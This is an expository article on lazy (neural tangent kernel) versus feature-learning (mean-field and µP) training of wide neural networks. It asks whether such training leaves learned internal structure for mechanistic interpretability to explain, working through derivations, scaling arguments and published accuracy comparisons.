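# Lazy and feature-learning training of neural networks, and whether there is learned structure to interpret

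## Features, circuits and the question of what training changes

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the network's internal parts. Researchers look inside image classifiers and language models for components that represent recognisable things, such as a curve, a grammatical role or a tendency to refuse a request, and for the connections through which those components affect one another. They mostly assume that training created the components. Since 2018, however, theorists have described conditions under which a wide network can learn its task while its inner layers hardly change from their random starting state. If large models train under those conditions, it is unclear what an explanation of their learned inner workings would describe.

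### Weights, activations and kernels

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text encoded as numbers, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, which the neuron passes on, is its *activation*. After training, the weights are the same for every input, while the activations vary. The *width* of a network, n, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, a layer between the input and output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, n is the dimension of the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer updates by adding its output. Depth is the number of layers.

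Training begins at *initialization*, when every weight receives a starting value, usually a random one, and proceeds by *gradient descent*. Each step measures the loss, a score for how wrong the outputs are on the training data, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient along the way, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity. Researchers can therefore measure what training changed inside a network, at least in the crude sense of comparing before with after.

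A *kernel* is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The simplest one multiplies the matching coordinates of the two inputs and adds the products. A kernel method keeps this function fixed during training. It predicts the label of a new input by comparing it with every training example and adding up the comparisons, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the training data. Neural networks also define kernels. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) uses one called the feature kernel, which is the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations on two inputs, divided by the layer's width n. If training leaves the feature kernel unchanged, any two inputs are exactly as similar in the last hidden layer as they were in the random starting network.

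Theorists distinguish two training regimes. In the *lazy* (or kernel) regime, the network stays close throughout training to its linear approximation in the weights around their initial values, and a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), governs what it learns. In the *feature-learning* (or rich) regime, training changes the hidden activations on a given input by an amount that does not vanish as the network gets wider.

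### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in their own sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the behaviour connected with it. The simplest such structure is a direction. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream of language models along which they can steer a model toward or away from refusing a request. The survey cautions that finding one such direction does not show that the model encodes refusal only there. More loosely, a feature is any property of the input that a neuron or a direction represents, and it counts as learned if training produced the representation.

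Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. Researchers usually address this with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how strongly each one is present. The SAE is trained to minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the size of z, which pushes most of its entries to zero. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary eight times as large has 32,768 directions, of which the SAE might use 32 for a given word. A researcher collects the passages on which one direction is most active and uses them to give it a label, such as "words of praise". The label is a hypothesis,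 and Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be illusory or play no causal part in the model.

A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text and "Mrs" now appears again. The first head has tagged each word with the word before it, so "Dalloway" carries the tag "Mrs". The second head finds the word with that tag and raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next.

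### Three meanings of feature learning

Theorists and interpretability researchers both say that networks learn features, but they don't always mean the same thing. Simon and colleagues describe the definition of a feature as "much debated" and list clarifying it among the field's open problems. The term has at least three meanings, which we can call movement, task relevance and intelligibility.

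*Movement* means only that hidden activations change. Yang and Hu define this precisely for a parameterization, which is a rule for how initial weight sizes, output multipliers and learning rates scale with the network's width n. Let Δx(ξ) be the change in the last hidden layer's activations on input ξ after t steps of training. A parameterization admits feature learning if the typical coordinate of Δx(ξ) does not shrink to zero as n goes to infinity, for at least one input, one number of steps and one choice of data, loss and learning-rate constant. This is a weak condition. It describes what a scaling rule permits, and a particular training run could satisfy it with changes that are not useful.

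Activations might, for instance, all rotate together. Each activation vector could move a long way, but the inner product between any two would stay the same, and so would the feature kernel. A new output layer trained on the rotated activations would do no better than one trained on the activations of the random starting network. Yang and Hu raise this possibility and rule it out for their class of parameterizations by proving that if the activations can move in the limit, so can the feature kernel. Their proof does not show whether the kernel moves in a helpful direction.

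*Task relevance* is the stronger idea that the activations change in a way that suits the task. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, measure it through geometry. The activation vectors for all the cat photographs in a test set form one cloud, and those for the dog photographs form another. The clouds have a high "manifold capacity" if a flat boundary can still separate them after a random projection onto a small number of dimensions. Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photograph collection, varying a scale factor that makes training lazier or richer. Test accuracy improved in both kinds of training, but the change in capacity tracked how rich the training was. They also observe that changes in representation can do harm, as when training on a new task destroys what a network had learned for an old one.

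A high capacity shows that the classes are well separated, but not what the network uses to tell them apart. The third meaning, *intelligibility*, is that people can understand the result. This is the meaning interpretability researchers usually care about, and it does not follow from the other two. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature as a subspace of a representation and treats whether it means anything to a person as a separate empirical question. The definition of a concept in the survey by Barez and colleagues likewise includes units of information that a network reuses consistently but that people have no word for.

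A change in the activations during training sometimes both serves the task and makes sense to a person. For example, small transformers that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face) come to represent numbers by waves of particular frequencies, which anyone who knows some trigonometry can understand. It is hard to generalise from such cases. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that interpretability lacks a theoretical framework for defining features formally or predicting when they will emerge. The theorists' distinction between lazy and rich training is precise, but, as Simon and colleagues concede, it is less helpful for understanding what features mean.

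### An argument that there is nothing to find

With this vocabulary it is possible to state the worry as an argument.

1. A mechanistic explanation describes internal structure that training produced.
2. Lazily trained networks have no such structure.
3. Very wide networks train lazily.
4. Large models are very wide.

Therefore there is nothing learned inside large models for a mechanistic explanation to describe.

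All four premises are disputed. It is also unclear whether "structure" means the same thing in the first two, as the argument requires. Interpretability researchers want intelligible structure, while the theorems about lazy training concern how much a network changes during training. Change could be treated as a precondition for intelligible structure, and Simon and colleagues report general agreement that feature learning requires at least that hidden activations change. Proof that a large model's activations did not change would then strongly support the conclusion. Proof that they did change would remove this reason for believing it, but would not show that the result is intelligible.

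The first premise ties explanation to training, but not everyone makes that connection. Simon and colleagues list working assumptions of interpretability, including that activations encode the state of internal variables, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can at some level describe. A network could meet all three whether or not training produced its parts, and researchers seldom check whether it did. *Position* (2026), which calls for the study of training dynamics, criticizes most circuit analysis for covering only one model, often at a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training). It gives the example of neurons that fire for one output class, such as a single type of object. These neurons once seemed a promising route to interpretability, but later work showed that they were left over from early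 training and had little bearing on the finished network's performance. Joshi and colleagues also note that automated scores for how well a verbal description fits a feature can be high even on random structure, so a convincing description is weak evidence that training produced the feature.

The plainest statement of the second premise is a forum post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, which draws on Yang and Hu. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a related account of infinitely wide networks.) The post describes feature learning as the process by which neurons come to represent things like curves, elements of grammar or cats. In the lazy limit, the functions that individual neurons compute do not change, so a car detector would have to exist at initialization, which the post calls "extremely unlikely for functions of any complexity". *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with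 Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) gives a more technical version, in which a network in this regime ends up nearly equivalent to linear regression on many fixed functions.

John Wentworth, commenting on the post, came to accept the theorem but doubted the interpretation. He argued that interpretability researchers often work with linear combinations of neurons, and that many tiny shifts can add up to a large one if they line up. The author granted that some combinations do move appreciably even in the limit, such as the one that weights each neuron by its effect on the output, but maintained that almost all combinations do not. The author also withdrew the claim that such networks cannot transfer what they learn to a new task, saying instead that they do so to the minimal extent possible. Wentworth wanted someone to apply the ordinary tools of circuit analysis to a lazily trained network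 and see what they found.

The kernel itself may also be worth interpreting. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes an attempt to find features with the empirical NTK, the same kernel computed on an actual finite network, possibly one that is already trained. However, the networks studied were not in the lazy regime, and the paper presents its extrapolation from lazy theory as speculative.

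The third premise, that very wide networks train lazily, is true for only some ways of making a network wide. Yang and Hu study a class of parameterizations and prove that, at infinite width, every stable one that lets the network's output change during training gives either feature learning or kernel behaviour, never both. The standard parameterization (initial weight variance proportional to one over a layer's input size, with one learning rate for all layers) gives kernel behaviour once the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable. Other scalings, including µP, give feature learning. The kernel result for the standard parameterization applies only in the infinite-width limit, and Yang and Hu stress that it does not contradict the feature learning seen in finite networks.

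The regime can also change while the width stays the same. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron network. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's weights grow and cluster around the directions of the smaller network's weights. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

Some evidence does support a link with width. In the discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, the author summarises a comparison between ordinary training and the corresponding kernel solution on finite networks. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR photographs and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but did not close it.

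Whether large models are wide in the sense the theory needs depends on what their width is compared with. When asked whether feature learning should break down as networks scale up, the post's author replied that developers usually increase depth along with width, and that a network approaches a fixed kernel only as the ratio of depth to width goes to zero. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* similarly says that the kernel formula holds for models "much wider than they are deep", with the right initialization, and that realistic models usually don't meet these conditions. Width can also be compared with the size of the dataset, and current models are narrow by that measure because their widths are far smaller.

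These arguments assume that infinite networks are a guide to finite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous surface. Many theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it. If it is wrong, theorems about infinite width may have little bearing on whether real models have learned structure. Even if it is right, one still has to find out which infinite limit a given model approximates, and the answer may differ between stages of training. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing language model to a new use, takes place close to the linear approximation, but this does not settle what happens in the much longer pretraining before it.

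## How lazy training works and why it freezes the hidden layers

An infinitely wide network in the lazy regime is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows which parts of the network training leaves alone. It starts from an approximation familiar from calculus. Near any point a smooth curve lies close to its tangent line, and the same is true of a network's output when one regards it as a function of the weights. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x, which for simplicity is a single number, and θ₀ for the initial weights. The first-order Taylor expansion around θ₀ is

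f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight at initialization. This is the *linearized network*. It is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, because the gradient can depend on x in complicated ways. Training it amounts to linear regression on a fixed description of each input, with one entry per weight. Training can change how heavily each entry counts toward the answer, but the entries themselves depend only on the architecture and the random starting weights.

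Any network stays close to its linearization for the first few steps of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, coined the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the network stays close to it until training stops.

A model with a single weight can show both lazy and non-lazy training. Consider f(w) = a(w² − 1), which takes no input. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the target is 1. The derivative is 2aw, which equals 2a at the start, so the linearized model is 2a(w − 1) and reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2a). The real model reaches it at w = √(1 + 1/a). With a = 30, these values are 1.0167 and 1.0165, so the linearization is very accurate. With a = 0.1, they are 6 and about 3.3, and the real model's output at w = 6 would be 3.5, far above the target.

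### From gradient descent to a kernel

Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on training inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous. The weights then change at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

Each training example pulls the weights along its own gradient, in proportion to its current error. By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, which gives

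df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K, the tangent kernel, measures how much a correction to the output on x′ also moves the output on x. If K is large for two photographs, training the network on one changes its output on the other. The equation holds for networks of any width, provided K is recomputed as the weights change. It is usually impossible to solve because K depends on the weights, which depend on the whole history of training.

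In the one-weight model, K is the squared derivative, 4a²w². Training raises it from 4a² to 4a²(1 + 1/a), a factor of 1 + 1/a. This is a factor of 11 when a = 0.1 but an increase of only about 3% when a = 30, so in the second case K can be treated as constant with almost no loss of accuracy.

If K does stay at its initial value, the equation becomes linear. Let X stand for all the training inputs, y for their targets and K(X,X) for the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. The training errors at time t are then the initial errors multiplied by the matrix exponential exp(−K(X,X)t). Adding up their effect on a new input x over the whole of training gives

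f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the output at initialization. If f₀ is zero, this reduces to

f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y.

This is the prediction of a kernel method that uses the NTK to measure similarity. The formula requires squared loss with no penalty on the weights, very small steps, training to convergence, an invertible matrix K(X,X), and a kernel that does not change during training.

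It also requires the network's initial output to be zero, which ordinary random weights do not ensure. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, kept the extra terms that a nonzero output introduces, which add a random function that is zero on the training points but varies elsewhere with the initialization. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, instead multiplied the network's output by a small constant. Chizat and colleagues subtracted the initial output, or initialized neurons in pairs whose contributions cancel.

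The kernel also determines the order in which a lazy network learns. The training errors split into components along the eigenvectors of K(X,X), and each component decays exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a pattern nearly constant across the digits, so a lazy network would correct an overall offset about 40 times faster than it would learn the next pattern. Training may stop before the network has fitted the components with very small eigenvalues.

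Everything so far assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that this holds for fully connected networks of infinite width. As the hidden layers get wider, the initial kernel approaches a fixed function that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the random draw. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel remains equal to that function during training. Their proof takes the layers to infinite width one after another and covers a limited training time.

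Later proofs relaxed these conditions. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed that when all hidden layers have the same width n and the learning rate is below a threshold, the outputs of the network and its linearization differ by order 1/√n throughout training. Arora and colleagues proved a version for finite networks, in which the width needed for a given accuracy grows with the depth and the number of training examples. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the mismatch between a network and its linearization also grew with the size of the dataset and shrank with width. A width that is sufficient for a few hundred images may therefore be far too small for a large dataset.

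### Why each neuron barely moves

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients layer by layer from the output backwards, explains how the output can change a great deal while the neurons hardly change at all. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(hᵢ), with hᵢ = wᵢ · x,

where φ is the nonlinearity, hᵢ is the input to neuron i before the nonlinearity, and the initial values of aᵢ and wᵢ do not depend on n. The factor 1/√n is there because n random terms of either sign add up to about √n, so dividing by √n keeps the initial output at a moderate size.

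The output's sensitivity to hᵢ is aᵢφ′(hᵢ)/√n. When gradient descent corrects an error on some training input x′, it moves the neuron's weights in proportion to this sensitivity, so hᵢ shifts by an amount of order 1/√n. On its way forward to the output, the shift passes through the same small factor a second time. The neuron's contribution to the change in output on x is therefore proportional to

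aᵢ² φ′(hᵢ) φ′(hᵢ′) (x · x′)/n,

where hᵢ′ is the neuron's value on x′. This is tiny, but there are n such contributions and they do not cancel. The output weight aᵢ appears squared, and φ′ is never negative for the usual nonlinearities, so all the terms have the same sign. Together they change the output by an amount that does not shrink with n.

With 10,000 neurons, for example, each might shift by about 0.01 and change the output by about 0.0001. These changes add up to 1 because gradient descent moves every neuron in whichever direction brings the output closer to its target. If the shifts had random signs, the total would be only about 0.01.

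The same argument applies to deeper networks, where the error signal reaching each hidden neuron is again of order 1/√n. It also applies to the standard parameterization, which puts the small factors into the initial weights. Yang and Hu showed that the learning rate in this parameterization must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable. Hidden neurons again move by about 1/√n or less.

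A similar calculation explains why the kernel stays put. For the network above it is a sum of two averages over neurons:

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ)φ(hᵢ′) + (x · x′)(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ² φ′(hᵢ)φ′(hᵢ′).

If φ is smooth and every aᵢ and hᵢ changes by about 1/√n, each average changes by at most about 1/√n. The first average is the feature kernel, so the similarities between inputs stay nearly fixed, as do the individual neurons.

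Lee and colleagues measured these changes in networks with three hidden layers, which they trained on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the middle layers. The kernel's change fell at close to 1/n, faster than their theorem guarantees. In a smaller test by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel of a network of width 500 grew visibly within 200 steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed.

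Training the "frozen" hidden weights still contributes to what the network learns. The first average in the kernel comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights, and the second does not vanish as the network widens. Jacot and colleagues make the same point about deep networks, where each activation changes less as width grows, but the changes together remain significant and let the lower layers learn. This supports part of John Wentworth's objection that many tiny shifts can add up, but each neuron's response and the geometry of the whole layer barely change. In the kernel limit of Word2Vec, an early method for learning vectors that represent words, Yang and Hu found that the vectors for American cities and states looked essentially random after training.

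### Laziness without great width

Chizat and colleagues argue that width is only one route to laziness, and that the underlying cause is the scale of the model's output. They compare two effects of a single gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivatives. Training is lazy when the loss falls a great deal before the derivatives have changed much. For squared loss, a model h with initial weights w₀ and target y* satisfies this condition if

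κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first factor is the distance the output has to travel, and the ratio compares the model's curvature with its slope.

Suppose the model is multiplied by a constant α, with its initial output kept at zero. The distance to the target stays the same, the second derivative grows by a factor of α, and the square of the first derivative grows by a factor of α², so κ falls as 1/α. In the one-weight model, κ is 1/(2a), which is 5 for a = 0.1 and about 0.017 for a = 30. When the multiplier is large, a slight movement of the weights brings the output to the target before the curvature matters.

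Their general theorem makes this precise for models with zero initial output. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by order 1/α, and the outputs of the model and its linearization also differ by order 1/α. They divide the loss by α² so that training proceeds at a comparable speed for every α. The theorem assumes only mild smoothness and isn't limited to neural networks. For squared loss, they also give an explicit bound on the mismatch. This bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is weaker for longer runs, but they remove the dependence on time for models with enough parameters to fit any target.

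Width affects whether training is lazy through an implicit choice of output scale. For a two-layer network that sums n neurons and multiplies the result by α(n), training becomes lazy as n grows if n·α(n) goes to infinity. The usual multiplier, 1/√n, meets this condition, but with the mean-field multiplier, 1/n, which does not, the neurons can keep moving however wide the network is.

The 200-neuron experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce isolates the effect of scale, since only the output multiplier α differs between its two runs. The 200-neuron student network computes (α/n) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x), where n is the number of neurons and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The inputs have two dimensions, so each neuron's weights wᵢ can be plotted as a point in the plane. At α = 0.1, a person could tell from the trained student's points how the three-neuron teacher network works. At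 α = 30, the lazy run, the points stay scattered at random, and a person could learn nothing about the teacher from them. The usual 1/√n multiplier corresponds to α = √200, or about 14, so the lazy run is somewhat beyond it.

In the original experiment, Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights rather than an explicit multiplier. For a two-layer ReLU network, this has much the same effect as changing the multiplier, because doubling every weight quadruples the output. They also measured the error on new data for a student with 50 neurons, trained on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. This error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model.

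### How accurate linearized networks were

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups compared trained networks with their lazy counterparts on image classification, mostly using CIFAR-10 photographs. Chizat and colleagues trained the VGG-11 classifier with output multipliers from 1 (the ordinary setting) to 10 million. As the multiplier rose, accuracy dropped significantly and then levelled off, as expected if the network had become effectively linear in its weights.

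They then tried to improve the lazy networks' accuracy by making them wider, with eight times the usual number of channels for VGG-11 and seven times for a ResNet (a network whose layers add their output to their input). To confirm that these networks were lazy, they compared which ReLU neurons were active on which inputs before and after training, and found that on average 100% of the pattern was unchanged. The linearized VGG-11 reached 61.7% accuracy on test images against 89.7% for the standard version, and the linearized ResNet reached 56.7% against 91.0%.

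These gaps of 28 and 34 points overstate how much freezing the features reduces accuracy. The linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, so they had failed to fit even the training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that gradient descent reduces some components of the error very slowly. Other methods with fixed features did much better on the same photographs, at 82.3% and 84.2%.

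Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the infinite-width kernel exactly and solving for its predictor without gradient descent. They compared this predictor with trained convolutional networks that had the same architecture and 1,024 channels, leaving out data augmentation and other common aids to accuracy. Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages the final activations over all positions in the image.

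| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Lazy or kernel version | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened (Chizat and colleagues) | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, widened (Chizat and colleagues) | 56.7% | 91.0% |
| 6 layers, pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 76.73% | 83.75% |
| 11 layers, pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 77.43% | 82.92% |
| 3 layers, no pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 64.47% | 59.97% |
| 21 layers, no pooling (Arora and colleagues) | 64.09% | 75.57% |

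With pooling and more than three layers, the kernel scored five to seven points below the trained network. Without pooling, the kernel scored between 64% and 66% at every depth tested, while the trained network improved from about 60% at three layers to 76% at 21. This may mean that extra layers help mainly when training can change what they compute, although the three-layer network is a weak comparison because it never fully fitted its training data.

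Kernels can also outperform neural networks when data are scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compares kernels of this kind with ResNet-34 on small random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the best kernel reached 36.57% accuracy and the ResNet 33.15%. The kernel's lead narrowed to about one percentage point at 640 images, and at 1,280 the ResNet could do better. A network trained on few examples may have too little information to improve on a good fixed kernel.

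Researchers drew different conclusions from such results about whether practical networks train lazily. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network on all of CIFAR-10 and found that its loss and accuracy closely followed those of its linearization. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might train lazily. Chizat and colleagues concluded that the wide networks that perform well are far from the lazy regime. These findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues used squared loss and chose learning rates small enough for the theory to apply. Their experiment shows that a practical architecture can train lazily, but not whether it does under the settings people normally choose. Lee and colleagues also warn that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, some outputs keep growing late in training and the mismatch with the linearized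 network can become much worse.

A later experiment showed that much of the accuracy gap comes from computing the kernel at random initial weights. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-20 normally at first, then linearized it around its current weights and trained only the linear model. Linearizing after three or four epochs (passes through the training data) gave a third or less of the error of linearizing at initialization. When they linearized after 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model essentially matched a network trained normally for all 200.

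The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs and then drifted slowly and steadily. Fort and colleagues also repeated the comparison with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, in case large steps had caused the difference. Ordinary training still beat the linear model when they made the switch within the first few epochs, but it had no advantage when they switched later. A network can therefore behave almost lazily for much of its training while relying on a kernel it learned at the beginning, and measurements from only the later period would miss that learning.

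## How mean-field and maximal-update scaling keep features moving

The neurons of a lazy network barely move because the factor 1/√n in front of the output shrinks the gradients that reach them. A smaller factor shrinks the gradients further but allows a much larger learning rate. With the right combination of the two, each neuron moves by an amount that does not depend on the width. Theorists call this combination mean-field scaling in two-layer networks, and the maximal update parameterization (µP) extends it to deep networks. Both allow networks to learn features no matter how wide they are.

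### One neuron's first update

Write the two-layer network as

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x),

where s is the output factor and the initial values of aᵢ and wᵢ do not depend on the width n. Training begins with one step on a single example x₀. Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for squared loss is the output minus the target. A step with learning rate η changes neuron i's input on any x by

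Δhᵢ(x) = −η χ s aᵢ φ′(hᵢ) (x₀ · x).

Only η and s depend on n, so each neuron's shift has size ηs. Together, the n neurons' shifts change the output by about n × s × ηs, or ηns². The output stays bounded only if η is at most about 1/(ns²), which limits each neuron's shift to about 1/(ns).

With the NTK factor, s = 1/√n, this limit is 1/√n and shrinks as the network widens. With the mean-field factor, s = 1/n, the learning rate can grow in proportion to n and the limit stays at 1. For 10,000 neurons, with every other quantity set to 1, the first step looks like this:

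| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output factor | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Shift in one neuron | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in output due to one neuron | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total change in output | 1 | 1 |

The output changes by the same amount in both columns. In the mean-field network each neuron has a hundredth of the influence on the output, so it has to move a hundred times as far. Yang and Hu show that these shifts generally correlate with the neurons' initial activations and do not average out, so the feature kernel moves too.

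At initialization, the sum over neurons is about √n, and the mean-field factor of 1/n reduces it to about 1/√n. An infinitely wide mean-field network therefore starts with an output of exactly zero on every input, although its hidden neurons are active. Yang and Hu prove that every stable, feature-learning infinite-width limit in their class also starts with zero output.

### Training as the movement of a population

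In a mean-field network the output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how many neurons there are of each type. One can plot each neuron as a point with coordinates (a, w), its output weight and its input weights. As n grows, the points merge into a continuous distribution ρ, and the output becomes

f(x) = ∫ a φ(w · x) dρ(a, w).

Training moves the points. For squared loss and very small steps, a neuron at (a, w) has the velocity

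da/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) φ(w · xⱼ), dw/dt = −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) a φ′(w · xⱼ) xⱼ.

The other neurons enter these equations only through f, the average over all of them. Physicists call such an average a mean field, hence the name. If v is the velocity at each point, the distribution ρ obeys ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv), the equation for a fluid that flows without gaining or losing material. Several groups derived this description in 2018, including Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach. Yang and Hu later derived a version for ordinary gradient steps on small batches of data.

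For a network without a nonlinearity, Yang and Hu reduce the infinite-width calculation to four numbers, so we can follow the population of neurons exactly. One example is f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢx, which takes a single number as input and is trained in very small steps to output 1 when x is 1. The neurons start as a round Gaussian cloud in the (a, w) plane. Those whose a and w have the same sign raise the output, and training stretches the cloud toward them. By the end, the cloud is about 1.55 times its original width along a = w and 0.64 times its original width along a = −w. The feature kernel at x = 1, which here is the average of w², rises from 1 to 1.41, and the tangent kernel rises from 2 to 2.83. Under NTK scaling, an infinitely wide version would reach the same output with both kernels unchanged and the cloud still round.

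The neuron populations of nonlinear networks can change shape in more interesting ways. Simon and colleagues describe groups of neurons that specialise in different aspects of the data. When the right answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, the first-layer weights grow along those directions. A learned feature in this limit is a change in the shape of the distribution of neurons, such as a new cluster. A very wide network has many neurons in each cluster, so describing the clusters may be enough to interpret it.

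### Why a factor of 1/n in every layer fails

*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) shows that networks with four or more layers of weights fail to learn when mean-field scaling is extended to them in the obvious way, with a factor of 1/n in front of every layer after the first. Each neuron in the second hidden layer averages n terms of random sign, so its input is about 1/√n. The signal shrinks again at each later layer, and the gradients also shrink on the way back. At infinite width the gradient is zero from the start. With the usual random initialization and learning rates that stay constant over training, the output either remains at its initial value or explodes.

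Hajjar and colleagues tried three ways of getting the weights of such networks to move. One uses very large learning rates for the first step only, and the network then learns features much as it would under µP. Another gives the initial weights a nonzero average, but at infinite width every weight in a given layer then receives the same update, so the neurons don't become different from one another as learning requires. The third leaves the bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input) unscaled, but the updates then depend only weakly on the input data. The second and third methods both hurt performance in their image classification experiments.

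### Two possible infinite-width limits

Yang and Hu use three sets of exponents to describe a large family of scaling rules called *abc-parameterizations*. Layer l multiplies its input by the weights Wˡ = n^(−aₗ) wˡ, where wˡ are the parameters that gradient descent adjusts. The initial entries of wˡ have standard deviation n^(−bₗ), and the learning rate is ηn^(−c), with η independent of width. Different exponents can describe the same training run. For example, adding θ to every aₗ while subtracting θ from every bₗ and 2θ from c does not change the function the network computes at any step.

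Whether a layer learns depends on how far its own weights move the neurons they feed. Yang and Hu estimate this movement as n^(−rₗ), with

rₗ = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c) + c − 1 + 2aₗ (+ 1 for the first layer),

where "out" marks the output layer. The minimum gives the strength of the error signal that arrives from the output. The terms c and 2aₗ give the size of the weight update. The −1 is there because a hidden neuron adds up n small changes that point the same way, and the first layer gets 1 back because its inputs do not grow in number with the width. The smallest of these exponents over the hidden layers, r, determines how much the last hidden layer's activations change in total.

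If r is negative, the activations blow up. Some other rules are trivial, meaning that the output never changes in the limit. Yang and Hu prove that for every rule that is neither unstable nor trivial,

- if r = 0, the network learns features and its feature kernel changes;
- if r > 0, the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

NTK scaling has r = 1/2, as does the standard parameterization with the learning rate it needs for stability. Two-layer mean-field scaling and µP have r = 0.

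This *dynamical dichotomy* between feature learning and kernel behaviour does not follow from the definitions alone, because Yang and Hu define kernel behaviour by how the output evolves, without mentioning features. A linear network with one hidden layer in which only the first layer trains both learns features and shows kernel behaviour. Yang and Hu exclude such cases by assuming a tanh nonlinearity or a smooth approximation to ReLU. Under this assumption there is no intermediate limit, such as one in which the kernel drifts according to a nonlinear equation of its own.

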